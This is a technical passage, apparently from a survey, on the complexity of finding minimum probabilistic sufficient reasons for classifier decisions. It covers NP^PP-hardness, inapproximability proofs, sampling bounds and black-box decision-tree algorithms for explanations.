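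Fixing either an intended feature or its helper guarantees that the clause is true. If both stay random, the clause is true with probability 3/4. Three such clauses are all true with probability 27/64, which is below one half, so a successful set leaves both features random in at most two clauses. It can therefore use at most two of its K features elsewhere. Fixing two bits of a three-bit XOR has no effect on its probability, because the XOR is equally likely to be 0 or 1 as long as one bit is random. Moving those features to the clauses that are still random therefore never lowers the probability.

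One can therefore assume that the explanation fixes exactly one feature per clause, either the intended feature or the helper. Every such set has K features, so the difficulty in these instances is finding which K features work.

In the example, K is 2 and the circuit now has 13 features: u, v, their two helpers, and three bits for each of r₁, r₂ and t. Fixing v and the helper of u gives a probability of 5/8. Fixing u and the helper of v gives 1/4, fixing both helpers gives 7/16, and fixing u and v gives 1/2, as in the table. Fixing v and one of the bits for r₁ leaves the clause for u open, and the probability is only 7/16.

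### Moving the threshold from one half to δ

The remaining step uses padding bits like those in the membership proof. For δ above one half, the circuit also outputs 1 whenever a padding condition with probability q holds, which raises a probability p to p + (1 − p)q. For example, if δ is 0.9, two padding bits can give q = 3/4, which raises 5/8 to 29/32, or about 0.906, and 1/2 to 7/8. The correct choice then reaches the threshold, while a set that had probability 1/2 does not. For lower thresholds, the circuit outputs the AND of its original output and the padding condition. The padding bits are all 0 in the instance, and the condition holds only if some of them are 1, so fixing any of them only makes output 1 less likely.

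Finally, the circuit must output 1 on the instance, so that the probability of output 1 is also the agreement probability. The proof therefore adds a block of n input bits, all 1 in the instance, and makes the circuit output 1 whenever the whole block is 1. This rarely changes the output on a random completion, because the block is so long that even with K of its bits fixed to 1, the rest are unlikely to all be 1.

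Even a tiny increase could raise a failing set's probability to δ if it was already close enough. Where needed, Wäldchen and colleagues prevent this with another padding condition that keeps failing sets far enough below δ. All these additions require on the order of d² bits, where d is the number of features before padding, so the whole reduction takes polynomial time.

The example does not need this extra condition, and a block of five bits is long enough. The finished classifier has 20 features. For δ = 0.9, the instance has exactly one δ-sufficient reason with at most two features. It consists of v and the helper of u, and its agreement probability is about 0.909. Finding it amounts to discovering that u must be 1 in the original formula.

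### What allowing exceptions does to the complexity

At δ = 1, where explanations must be exact, the problem for circuits is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. By Toda's theorem, NP^PP contains the entire polynomial-time hierarchy, including Σ₂ᵖ, so the exact problem reduces to the problem for any threshold below 1, such as δ = 0.9. A fast algorithm for probabilistic explanations of circuits would therefore also give the size of the smallest exact ones. No reduction in the other direction is known. If one existed, NP^PP would equal Σ₂ᵖ and the hierarchy would collapse to its second level, which complexity theorists generally consider unlikely.

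Allowing exceptions raises the known worst-case complexity of finding a smallest explanation. No one has proved that the two complexity classes differ, and such a proof would also show that P differs from PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

The complexity increases because a candidate set is harder to check. A single completion with a different class proves that a set is not an exact reason, but at δ = 0.9 a set can have a huge number of such completions and still qualify. No short certificate is known for either answer, and an exact check seems to require counting completions.

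But the theorem compares the hardest circuits for each threshold, which may differ. For some classifiers, allowing exceptions makes the problem trivial. Take any circuit g and an instance on which it outputs 1. Add 50 new features, all 1 in the instance, and let f output 1 if g does or if any new feature is 0. A random input has a 0 among the new features with probability 1 − 2^(−50), so the empty set is a δ-sufficient reason even at δ = 0.999999. An exact reason must also guarantee an output of 1 when all 50 are 1, where f equals g. So the minimum exact reasons for f are the same as those for g, and finding them can be as hard as for any circuit.

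### Other problems of the same difficulty

Littman and colleagues studied NP^PP because of planning under uncertainty, where a planner looks for a short sequence of actions with random effects that is likely enough to reach a goal. In their example, someone wants to build a sand castle. Digging a moat succeeds with probability 1/2. Building the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't, and a failed attempt to build may destroy the moat. Digging twice and then building succeeds with probability 0.44. Trying to build three times without digging succeeds with probability 0.58, so the best plan is not obvious even with three steps.

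In this small example, we can work out every plan by hand. When a compact set of rules describes many possible situations, deciding whether a given sequence of actions succeeds with more than a required probability is PP-complete, and deciding whether such a sequence exists is NP^PP-complete. Checking a δ-sufficient reason and finding one differ in the same way.

Another example comes from Bayesian networks, which describe how random variables depend on one another. Kwisthout (2011), in *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks*, uses a small medical network to ask which combination of two diseases, metastatic cancer and Paget's disease, is most likely in a patient with severe headaches, impaired memory and a clear CT scan. The most likely combination is neither disease, with probability 0.78. Finding it requires comparing the four combinations and, for each, summing over unobserved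 variables, such as whether the patient has a brain tumour. This is known as MAP inference, and Park and Darwiche (2011), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, show that it is NP^PP-complete. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) lists tuning a network's parameters as another NP^PP-complete problem and calls such problems "highly intractable".

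That description applies to the worst case. Littman and colleagues were more hopeful about typical cases, because early experiments suggested that random instances of PP problems behave much like random instances of NP problems. Since heuristics for NP problems often work well in practice, Littman and colleagues thought similar methods might work for E-Maj-Sat. The reduction described here goes from E-Maj-Sat to explanations, so using such a heuristic to find explanations would require a reduction in the other direction, which exists because both problems are complete for the same class.

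### Search and counting

The name NP^PP reflects two separate difficulties. The NP part is searching through the possible sets. An image with 784 black-or-white pixels has about 80 million sets of three pixels and about 2 × 10^22 sets of ten. The PP part is checking one of these sets. For a set of ten, this means determining whether at least a share δ of the 2^774 completions of the remaining pixels have the same class as the image.

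E-Maj-Sat combines search and counting. If k equals the number of variables, nothing is left to count, and the problem is ordinary satisfiability. The problem is whether most assignments satisfy the formula if k is 0, since there is then nothing to choose. In the classifier that the reduction builds, the search is over the choice between u_i and v_i in each pair, and the counting is over the random variables in r.

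Counting is hard even without the search, as Kwisthout shows. Given a formula φ and a new variable z, the formula "φ or z" is true for every assignment with z = 1. These are exactly half of all assignments, so "φ or z" is true for more than half if and only if φ is satisfiable. An algorithm that solves majority questions can therefore solve satisfiability. So limiting explanations to a constant size, say three features, does not make the problem easy for circuits. The number of candidate sets is then polynomial, but checking each one still requires counting.

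The instances that make checking hard have probabilities very close to the threshold. The step that duplicates variables divides the distance from one half by 2^k, so with k = 20, a share of 3/4 in the original formula becomes a probability of about 0.50000024. If a user can tolerate errors on sets this close to the threshold, sampling can replace exact counting, but it is still necessary to search for a small set.

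The search can be hard even when exact counting is easy. Counting completions takes polynomial time for a decision tree, but finding a minimum δ-sufficient reason is NP-hard. Park and Darwiche found the same for MAP inference in polytrees, which are Bayesian networks whose connections form no loops. Computing a single probability in such a network is easy, but MAP inference is still NP-complete, and no efficient algorithm can approximate it well unless P = NP.

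## Why the smallest size cannot be approximated

The NP^PP theorem concerns an exact threshold and an exact minimum size, but few users of an explanation need either. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore relaxed both requirements. Allowing a small error in the agreement probability makes a candidate set easy to check, but finding a small set remains hard even when a very large error in its size is allowed.

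### A gap below the threshold

A probability gap γ allows an algorithm to either accept or reject a set whose agreement probability falls between δ − γ and δ. With δ = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, the algorithm must accept a set with agreement 0.9 and reject one with agreement 0.79, but it may do either with a set at 0.85. In the gapped problem, the answer is "yes" if some set of at most k features is δ-sufficient and "no" if every such set has agreement below δ − γ. Otherwise, either answer counts as correct.

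To check one set, draw n random completions and accept the set if the share with the same class as x is at least δ − γ/2, the middle of the gap. A wrong verdict requires this share to differ from the true agreement probability by at least γ/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of n independent draws misses its expected value by t or more, in a given direction, with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Setting t = γ/2 gives an error probability of at most

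e^(−nγ²/2), which is at most 1/3 when n ≥ 2 ln 3 / γ².

For γ = 0.1, this means 220 completions. The bound is cautious. With δ = 0.9 and 220 completions, a set with agreement exactly 0.9 fails the test less than 1 per cent of the time, and one with agreement 0.8 passes about 4 per cent of the time. Replacing ln 3 with ln 1,000,000 guarantees an error below one in a million and raises the number of completions to 2,764.

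The number of completions required depends only on γ and the tolerated error, so a classifier with a million features needs no more completions than one with ten. But the number grows quickly as the gap narrows. In the NP^PP proof, duplicating 20 variables reduced a difference of 1/4 to about 0.00000024. Detecting a difference that small takes about 4 × 10^13 completions, and each further duplicated variable multiplies that number by four.

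For a fixed gap, the sampling test is a BPP algorithm, so the gapped problem belongs to NP^BPP. A nondeterministic machine can guess a set of at most k features and use a BPP oracle to check it. The test may accept or reject a set inside the gap, but this does not affect the answer, because there is a δ-sufficient set to guess when the correct answer is "yes", and no set of the permitted size lies in the gap when it is "no".

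Without a gap, allowing exceptions raised the known complexity for circuits from Σ₂ᵖ to NP^PP. With a gap, a small probabilistic explanation is no harder to find than a small exact one, because the argument that Sipser, Gács and Lautemann used in 1983 to place BPP inside Σ₂ᵖ also places the gapped problem there. The probabilistic explanation is probably easier to find, since most complexity theorists expect that BPP equals P, which would make NP^BPP equal to NP.

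Very short explanations even become easy to find in theory, because for a fixed explanation size the number of classifier runs grows only polynomially with d. A 784-pixel image has about 80 million sets of three pixels. With γ = 0.1, checking 3,860 completions for each set keeps the chance of misjudging even one of them below one third, and takes about 3 × 10^11 runs of the classifier. Sampling does not reduce the number of candidate sets, so there are still far too many sets of ten pixels to try.

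### What the theorem rules out

The search remains hard even if we accept a set somewhat larger than necessary, because no useful guarantee on its size is possible unless P = NP. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, under this condition, no polynomial-time algorithm for circuits has approximation factor d^(1−α), for any δ and α strictly between 0 and 1 and any γ with 0 ≤ γ < δ.

With α = 1/2, the excluded factor is √d. With α = 0.1 and a million features, the factor is about 250,000, so an algorithm with that guarantee could return 250,000 features where one would be enough. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even this for large d.

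The task in the theorem is easy in other ways too. The algorithm only has to return a size, not a set, and the gap allows several correct sizes. A size k is correct if some set of k features reaches δ − γ and no smaller set reaches δ. The algorithm has factor r if its answer is at least k and at most rk for some correct size k.

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, give a shorter proof for the case without a gap. They describe the result as ruling out "any non-trivial approximation factor", which is slightly too strong. Suppose there is a gap, and an algorithm uses sampling to test every set of up to three features. If any set passes, it returns the size of the smallest one. If none passes, the minimum is at least four, so returning d overestimates it by a factor of at most d/4. Testing larger sets gives d/5,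 d/6 and so on. These factors are better than d, but for large d they are still above d^(1−α), so the theorem does not exclude them. They are of little use, however, since d/4 is already 196 for an image of 784 pixels.

### A formula inside a classifier

The proof is a reduction from satisfiability. Given a formula Φ with n variables, the reduction builds a classifier and an instance that have a small explanation if Φ is satisfiable and only very large ones otherwise.

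The classifier has q features, called copies, for each variable of Φ, and treats the variable as 1 only if all q copies are 1. Every feature is 1 in the instance, so fixing all the copies of a variable sets it to 1. If the copies stay free, each is a coin flip, and the variable is 1 with probability only 2^(−q). Choosing which copies to fix amounts to choosing an assignment for Φ.

The classifier also has a long block of additional features. It outputs 1 if Φ is true or if every feature in the block is 1. This guarantees that the instance has class 1 even if Φ is unsatisfiable. It also means that fixing the whole block is always an explanation, though a long one.

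For example, let Φ be "(a or b) and (not a or not b)", which is true when exactly one of a and b is 1. Each variable has five copies, and a long block is left free.

| Copies fixed | Number of features fixed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.06 |
| those of a | 5 | 0.97 |
| those of b | 5 | 0.97 |
| those of a and b | 10 | almost 0 |

The two sets with high agreement correspond to the two satisfying assignments.

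The number of copies must be large enough that the free variables all come out as 0 with probability at least δ. The chance that at least one of n variables comes out as 1 is at most n·2^(−q), so it is enough to take

q = ⌈log₂(n / (1 − δ))⌉.

This grows slowly as δ approaches 1. Ten variables need seven copies each at δ = 0.9 and 24 each at δ = 0.999999.

### A worked instance with ten variables

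The goal is to show that an algorithm that approximates the smallest size within a factor of √d could decide whether a formula is satisfiable. Suppose the formula has ten variables, δ = 0.9, and the gap is 0.8, so a set needs agreement of only 0.1 to be acceptable. If setting every variable to 0 makes the formula true, we already know the formula is satisfiable, so we can assume that it doesn't.

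With seven copies per variable, there are 70 copies in all. Let the block have 19,605 features, which makes d = 19,675.

If the formula is satisfiable, we can choose one satisfying assignment and fix the seven copies of each variable it sets to 1, which is at most 70 features in total. Each of the other variables is 1 with probability 1/128, so all of them are 0 with probability at least 1 − 10/128, or about 0.92. When they are all 0, the formula is true and the output is 1. Fixing these features is therefore enough for δ = 0.9.

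Now suppose the formula is unsatisfiable. The output is then 1 only if all 19,605 features in the block are 1. Any set of at most 19,601 features leaves at least four of them free. The free features are set by fair coin flips, so they are all 1 with probability at most 1/16, which is below 0.1. A set therefore needs at least 19,602 features to reach even 0.1 agreement.

The square root of 19,675 is about 140.27. An algorithm with this approximation factor would return at most 9,818 for a satisfiable formula, since 70 × 140.27 is just under 9,819, and at least 19,602 for an unsatisfiable one. Comparing its answer with 19,601 would therefore decide satisfiability.

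The deletion algorithm shows why a small explanation is hard to find. Suppose the formula is satisfiable, but setting every variable to 1 doesn't satisfy it. If the algorithm tries to drop the copies first, it drops all 70, because the fixed block alone guarantees class 1, and then it has to keep the whole block. If it tries to drop the block first, it also has to keep all of it, because the fixed copies make the formula false and freeing even one block feature lowers the agreement to 1/2. Either way it returns 19,605 features when 70 would be enough. It could end with at most 70 by first dropping the copies of exactly those variables that are 0 in a satisfying assignment, and then the block, but finding that order requires finding the assignment.

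### Lengthening the block

The same construction works for every factor d^(1−α), because the block can be as long as we like. Let k = nq be the number of copies, and let the block have m + p features, where p is large enough that 2^(−p) is below δ − γ. In the worked instance, p is 4 and m is 19,601. A satisfiable formula gives an explanation with at most k features, and an unsatisfiable one requires more than m. An algorithm with factor d^(1−α) can distinguish the two cases if

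k · d^(1−α) < m.

Since d = k + m + p, a longer block raises both sides of the inequality. The right side grows in proportion to m and the left side only like m^(1−α), so the inequality holds once m is somewhat larger than k^(1/α). Wäldchen and colleagues make m at least (2k)^(1/α) + 1, which is 140² + 1 = 19,601 for k = 70 and α = 1/2. Their formula also includes another lower limit on m, which is only 1,452 here. For any fixed α, this length is polynomial in n, so the reduction runs in polynomial time.

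The polynomial can be enormous. With α = 0.1, the block for a ten-variable formula needs about 3 × 10^21 features. The theorem describes what happens as d grows without limit, but at realistic sizes the construction gives much weaker results.

A classifier for black-and-white images of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features. With the same thresholds of 0.9 and 0.1, a formula with 100 variables needs 1,000 copies, and the remaining features can go into the block. The sizes in the two cases then differ by a factor of about 49. But modern satisfiability solvers usually solve 100-variable formulas quickly, so this is little evidence that the explanation is hard to find. A formula with 1,000 variables needs 14,000 copies, which reduces the factor to 2.6. The construction therefore gives little reason to think that approximating the size within a factor of, say, 20 is infeasible for images this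 large.

### Why agreement has to be able to fall

Wäldchen and colleagues note that the construction depends on agreement falling when features are added to an explanation. In the two-variable example, fixing the copies of b as well as those of a lowers the agreement from 0.97 to almost 0.

If adding features never lowered agreement, fixing all the copies would be at least as good as fixing any selection of them. Evaluating Φ once, with every variable set to 1, would then show whether any selection works. This is true of formulas without negation, which are satisfiable only if setting every variable to 1 satisfies them. For other formulas, the hard part is deciding which copies to leave out.

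The construction also fails at δ = 1, where a sufficient reason stays sufficient when features are added. An exact reason must hold for every completion, including those in which the free copies of a variable are all 1, so leaving them free no longer sets the variable to 0.

Bassan and colleagues use a similar idea without copies. They take the values of the free features from a data set with a single input whose features are all 0, instead of flipping coins. Fixing a feature can then represent setting a variable to 1, and leaving it free can represent setting the variable to 0. A single run of the classifier can check a set, but finding even a subset-minimal explanation is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. In their construction, such an explanation contains every feature exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

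These proofs work only for classifiers that can contain an arbitrary formula. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that their theorem also applies to representations in which exact counting is easy, but the proof does not show this, because quickly converting its classifier into such a representation would let us determine by counting whether Φ is satisfiable. The smallest size is also hard to approximate for decision trees, which do allow easy counting, but showing this takes a different proof.

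### Randomised algorithms

Wäldchen and colleagues state the theorem for deterministic algorithms. Their proof also limits randomised algorithms, though they do not say so. This matters because the natural way to check a set is to sample completions, which requires randomness.

Suppose a randomised polynomial-time algorithm achieved factor √d with probability at least two thirds on every input. Running it on the classifier built from a formula and comparing the answer with m would then correctly decide whether the formula is satisfiable, with the same probability. Satisfiability would therefore be in BPP, and so would all of NP, because every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability. That would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, and complexity theorists consider it about as unlikely as P = NP.

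The theorem would become unconditional if someone proved P ≠ NP. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, report that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, and they quote Aaronson as feeling for the first time that a proof "is not far". They add that a proof of P = NP would not necessarily provide an algorithm fast enough to use. If P = NP, the theorem would no longer apply, but approximating the size of an explanation could remain impractical.

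### Hard circuits and trained networks

One objection is that nobody trains classifiers like these. In the worked example, a random input sets the whole block to 1 with probability 2^(−19,605), so training data made of random inputs would never include a case that shows the block's effect.

Wäldchen and colleagues weigh this objection differently in the 2019 and 2021 versions of their paper. In 2019, they stress that they analysed the worst case and that people regularly solve optimisation problems that are NP-hard in general. In 2021, they conclude that practical guarantees are infeasible for any networks powerful enough to represent arbitrary logical functions. As with the NP^PP theorem, limiting the number of layers or the size of the weights would not exclude the hard instances.

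It is possible to check this directly. The formula

relu(1 − Σ relu(1 − aᵢ))

computes the AND of any number of bits aᵢ, using only the weights 1 and −1 and the constant 1. One layer of units computes the inner terms, and a unit in the next layer combines them. This gives the AND of the copies of each variable and the AND of the block. A third layer detects clauses that are false, a fourth checks that there are none, and a fifth combines the result with the block. Satisfiability is NP-complete even when every clause has at most three literals, and for such formulas these five layers are enough, with all weights and constants between −2 and 2. A larger formula makes the network wider but not deeper.

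Wäldchen and colleagues argue that stricter limits on depth or weights would defeat the purpose of neural networks. They think any useful restriction would have to depend on the networks' training data, but in 2021 they considered the structure of such data too poorly understood for this. Until it is better understood, they recommend heuristics and thorough numerical tests.

Their reply shows that hard networks exist within ordinary architectures, but neither it nor the theorem establishes whether training produces them. The theorem shows that, unless P = NP, no guarantee can cover every network of a given architecture.

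Restricting how features interact can lower the complexity more than restricting depth. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) covers models that add up separate functions of the individual features. For these models, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a minimum exact reason with O(n) calls to an NP oracle, where n is the number of features. For general networks, the corresponding problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

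The same objection applies to hardness results for other kinds of explanation, which are also worst-case results. A counterfactual explanation changes the input as little as possible to obtain a different prediction. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a solution within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best one, even for simple neural networks. Here n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. The factor can be so large because the quantity to minimise is the size of the change, rather than a number of features, which could never exceed d.

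### A heuristic on trained networks

Macdonald and colleagues regard the hardness results as a justification for heuristics, and they tested one on trained image classifiers. Their method gives each pixel a score between 0 and 1, rather than either fixing it or leaving it free, and mixes its original value with random noise in that proportion. It looks for scores that keep both their sum and the expected squared change in the classifier's output small. Because the scores are continuous, it can use gradient descent instead of searching through sets of pixels.

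To avoid sampling at every step, the method estimates the mean and variance of each layer's output from those of the layer before, treating the values as normally distributed. This is an approximation, so the method does not guarantee any particular agreement probability.

Macdonald and colleagues compared their method with seven other explanation methods on 50 images of handwritten digits and 50 colour photographs. The networks classified 99 per cent of the test digits and 93.5 per cent of the test photographs correctly. For each method, they started from random pixels, restored the original ones in order of their scores, and measured how far the network's output still was from its original value. On the digits, this error fell fastest with their method. On the photographs, it fell fastest with their method while few pixels were restored, but other methods did better once many were.

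The results show that a heuristic can find useful small sets in trained networks. The heuristic has an advantage in this test because it minimises nearly the same error that the test measures. More importantly, nobody knows the smallest possible set for any of these images, so the comparison cannot show whether the sets were twice or 50 times as large as necessary.

Sampling also can't determine whether a much smaller explanation exists. If a heuristic returns 70 pixels, sampling 220 completions gives a reasonable check that their agreement is high enough. But showing that no set of seven pixels would be enough requires ruling out every such set, and a 784-pixel image has about 3.5 × 10^16 of them.

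## Guarantees for random inputs to black-box classifiers

The inapproximability theorem of Wäldchen and colleagues concerns algorithms that must succeed on every instance. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) gives an efficient algorithm that succeeds on most instances. The algorithm treats the classifier as a black box. It queries the classifier on inputs it chooses and observes their classes, without needing access to the circuit or the weights.

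### Average certificate complexity

"Certificate" is another word for a sufficient reason. The certificate complexity of f at x is the size of a minimum exact reason for x. The average certificate complexity, C(f), is the average of this size over uniformly random inputs.

For the eight-bit detector of three consecutive zeros, the sizes are as follows.

| Inputs | Number | Size of a minimum exact reason |
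|---|---|---|
| Class 1 (three zeros in a row) | 107 | 3 |
| Class 0, with positions 3 and 6 both 1 | 64 | 2 |
| 10011001 | 1 | 4 |
| All other inputs of class 0 | 84 | 3 |

The average is 705/256, or about 2.75.

The average explanation size, C(f), can be small even when some inputs need large explanations. If a classifier outputs 1 only when all of its 20 features are 1, any one feature that equals 0 is enough to explain an output of 0. The all-ones input needs all 20 features, but it is one input in about a million, so C(f) is about 1.00002.

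### What the theorem promises

Let ε be the share of exceptions an explanation may have, so the threshold is δ = 1 − ε, and let β be the share of inputs on which the algorithm may fail. For every classifier f and a uniformly random instance x, with probability at least 1 − β, the algorithm returns a (1 − ε)-sufficient reason whose size is at most polynomial in C(f), 1/ε and 1/β. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in these quantities and d.

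The size limit does not depend on d, so adding irrelevant features would not raise it. But combining the bounds in the proof gives a limit on the order of C(f)⁶/(εβ)³⁰. With ε = β = 0.1, the denominator alone contributes a factor of 10⁶⁰, far more than the number of features in any real classifier. The explanations may be much shorter in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Koriche and Bounia (2026), who develop a spectral method for global explanations in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, describe the drawback of the result as "larger and less precise explanations".

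The size limit also depends on the size of exact reasons, although the algorithm returns probabilistic ones. In the earlier linear model with one heavy feature and 999 light ones, the heavy feature alone is enough for almost every input at δ = 0.999999. An exact reason needs 251 features for nearly all inputs where the heavy feature is on, and one feature where it is off. C(f) is therefore about 126, and the limit does not reflect how much smaller reasons can be when exceptions are allowed.

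### Explanations from a decision tree

The features a decision tree tests on the way to a leaf determine the class, so they form an exact sufficient reason for the tree's decision. If a tree T agrees with f on nearly all inputs, the features T tests on input x should also form a good probabilistic reason for f(x).

Suppose ε = β = 0.1 and T disagrees with f on at most εβ/2, or 0.5 per cent, of all inputs. The completions of a path are the inputs that reach its leaf. If more than 5 per cent of inputs were in leaves where T and f disagree more than 10 per cent of the time, the total disagreement would exceed 0.5 per cent. So at least 95 per cent of inputs reach a leaf with at most 10 per cent disagreement. T gives the wrong class to at most another 0.5 per cent of inputs. For the remaining inputs, at least 94.5 per cent of the total, the path to the leaf is a 0.9-sufficient reason.

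The algorithm then checks the path's features by sampling completions. If their agreement is too low, it reports failure instead of returning them.

The explanation is short only if T is shallow. Every shallow tree provides short reasons, and Clifford Smyth proved in 2002 that the converse, that short reasons imply a shallow tree, holds approximately, settling a conjecture Gábor Tardos made in 1989. Blanc and colleagues derive from Smyth's theorem that some tree of depth on the order of C(f)²/ε⁹ agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of inputs.

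### Choosing the features

Smyth's theorem shows that a shallow tree exists, but the algorithm still has to find one. It uses noise sensitivity, the probability that f changes its output when each feature of a random input has probability p of being replaced by a fresh coin flip. A feature's score is the average drop in noise sensitivity from fixing that feature to a random value. The tree tests the feature with the highest score first.

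Consider a classifier that outputs 1 when exactly one of two particular features is on. With p = 0.1, noise changes its output with probability 0.095. Fixing one of the two features lowers this to 0.05, so each has a score of 0.045. All other features score 0.

Anchors, by contrast, grow by adding whichever feature most raises the agreement probability. In this example, fixing any single feature leaves the agreement at 1/2, so this rule doesn't distinguish the two relevant features from the rest. Blanc and colleagues point out that it may add all d − 2 irrelevant features. Standard methods for learning decision trees, such as CART, have the same weakness because they choose the feature that, on its own, correlates best with the output. *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) introduced a noise-based rule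 to avoid this. The rule also counts correlations between the output and combinations of features, and gives large combinations less weight.

To score all d features, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2020), in *Reconstructing Decision Trees*, draw a random input and a noisy copy and query f on both. If the classes differ, every feature that changed gains 1 and every feature that stayed the same loses a small amount (1/19 when p = 0.1). Averaged over many pairs, these amounts approach the true scores. Each pair provides information about every feature, so the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of d.

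The same paper proves that choosing features greedily in this way works. The proof tracks the average noise sensitivity remaining at the leaves. While the tree is still a poor approximation of f, each new level lowers this average by at least a fixed amount. The average can't fall below zero, so the tree becomes accurate after a limited number of levels. The 2020 paper with Gupta claimed a similar result, but its proof relied on an inequality that later turned out to be false. The 2022 version of *Reconstructing Decision Trees* does not use that inequality, so the error does not affect the explanation algorithm.

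### Building only one path

A complete tree of depth 30 has more than a billion leaves, but any one input passes through only 30 tests. The algorithm therefore computes only the path that x follows. If feature 7 has the highest score at the root and is 1 in x, the algorithm fixes feature 7 at 1 and scores the other features again, querying f only on inputs where feature 7 is 1. It repeats this process until it reaches the chosen depth.

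If a user later asks about an input where feature 7 is 0, the algorithm can compute that branch then. As long as it reuses the same random choices, all its explanations come from the same tree, even though it never builds the whole tree. Blanc and colleagues call this "implicit" learning. It lets them use a tree far too large to store, which is useful because a complex classifier may have no accurate small tree.

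### Why this does not contradict the hardness theorem

The worked example in the inapproximability proof shows how both results can hold. In a random input, all ten variables are 0 with probability about 0.92, and the class is then almost always 0. For these inputs, even the empty set is a 0.9-sufficient reason. The input that encodes satisfiability, in which every feature is 1, is one of 2^19,675 inputs, so the algorithm may fail on it.

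The measure of size also differs. Fixing these features gives an exact reason for an input of class 0: one 0 in the block, one copy that is 0 for each variable with value 0, and all seven copies for each variable with value 1. This takes about 11.5 features on average, and inputs for which the formula is true need no block feature. C(f) is therefore at most about 11.5 whether or not the formula is satisfiable, whereas the smallest size for the all-ones instance depends on satisfiability.

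If the size limit is based on C(f), the algorithm must also be allowed to fail on some inputs. One example is the classifier that outputs 1 only when all d of its features are 1. On the all-ones input, leaving one feature free reduces the agreement to 1/2, so a reason needs all d features even at δ = 0.9. Since C(f) is close to 1, no algorithm could meet the size limit on that input, however long it ran. An algorithm might instead find reasons of nearly minimum size for most random inputs. The inapproximability theorem does not rule this out, but Blanc and colleagues do not achieve it.

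In *Certification with an NP oracle*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) show that the difficulty of finding a small reason depends on which minimum its size is compared with. They require exact reasons for every input of a circuit and allow a randomised algorithm to use an NP oracle. Let m be the size of the largest minimum reason over all inputs. For any input x, their algorithm finds a reason with on the order of m⁵ features. But approximating the minimum size for x itself within a factor of d^(1−α) is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for every constant α > 0. In practice, a satisfiability solver could replace the oracle, so a fast solver would help with the first task but probably not with the second.

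### Explaining one particular input

The algorithm is not guaranteed to find an explanation for a particular decision. The sampling test detects a bad result, but the user then has no explanation.

The guaranteed success rate also applies to uniformly random inputs, so the algorithm could fail on every real input. There are 2^784 black-and-white images of 784 pixels. Even if 2^700 of them looked like handwritten digits, those would make up only about 5 × 10^(−26) of the total. The algorithm could fail on all of them and still meet its guarantee with β set to one in a million. Blanc and colleagues name the restriction to binary features and uniform inputs as their main limitation. The restriction comes from the analysis of the tree-learning method, and they do not believe it is necessary.

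Even when the algorithm succeeds, its explanation may be far larger than necessary for x. Suppose f outputs 1 if feature 1 is on or if an odd number of the other features are on. Feature 1 alone explains half of all inputs. The other half need at least d − 1 features for an exact reason, so C(f) is about d/2 and the theorem gives no useful size limit for any input. All paths in the tree also have the same length, so inputs with a one-feature reason get explanations as large as the rest. One could test shorter initial parts of the path by sampling and keep the first that passes, but the theorem does not limit its length.

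### Later results

For monotone models, whose output never falls when a feature rises from 0 to 1, guarantees are possible without random inputs or exceptions. Checking whether a set is an exact reason takes one query, because setting every free feature to the value least favourable to the class gives the worst completion. Deleting features one at a time then takes about d queries and returns at most m features, where m is again the size of the largest minimum reason. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that achieves the same size with on the order of m⁸ log d queries. With a million features and ignoring constant factors, that is about 130,000 queries instead of a million for m = 3, but about 1.3 million for m = 4.

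They also prove that arbitrary black boxes can require on the order of 2^m queries if the explanation must be exact. Their hard classifiers output 1 only when m hidden features have particular values. Nearly every query returns 0 and reveals almost nothing, so with m = 30 an algorithm needs about a billion queries to find even one hidden feature. If the explanation may have exceptions, an input of class 0 needs no search, because the empty set already has agreement 1 − 2^(−m). This does not help with the tiny share of inputs in class 1.

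Implicit trees are also useful for counterfactual explanations. In *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) build implicit trees that match monotone classifiers exactly. They then search paths close to the one x follows for the smallest change to x that alters its class.

There has been some progress on removing the restriction to uniform inputs, but for learning classifiers rather than explaining them. *Lifting uniform learners via distributional decomposition* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2023) converts learning algorithms for uniform inputs into algorithms for other distributions. It uses a decision tree to divide the distribution into nearly uniform pieces, then learns each piece separately. For general distributions, this requires samples with chosen features fixed to chosen values. *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning*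 (2025) gives a method that needs only random examples.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) give a guarantee for each individual input x, using linear constraints instead of sets of features. They approximate the classifier f by a linear function that has at most s non-zero weights and gives the correct output at x. With classes coded as −1 and 1, they define the error as a quarter of the mean squared difference between this function and f. They average over random inputs that concentrate more closely around x as σ increases. Among inputs with the same weighted sum as x, the share in a different class from x is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^s times the error. With five non-zero weights, this factor is 32 for uniform inputs (σ = 0) but about 1.3 at σ = 3.

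This guarantee is useful only if an accurate linear function exists. For the classifier that outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is on, every linear function has an error above 1/4 under the uniform distribution. With two weights the factor is 4, so the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing, even though those two features are an exact reason for every input. Blanc and colleagues' tree handles this classifier easily, because after it tests one of the two features, the other determines the class.

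## Decision trees: minimum and subset-minimal explanations are both hard

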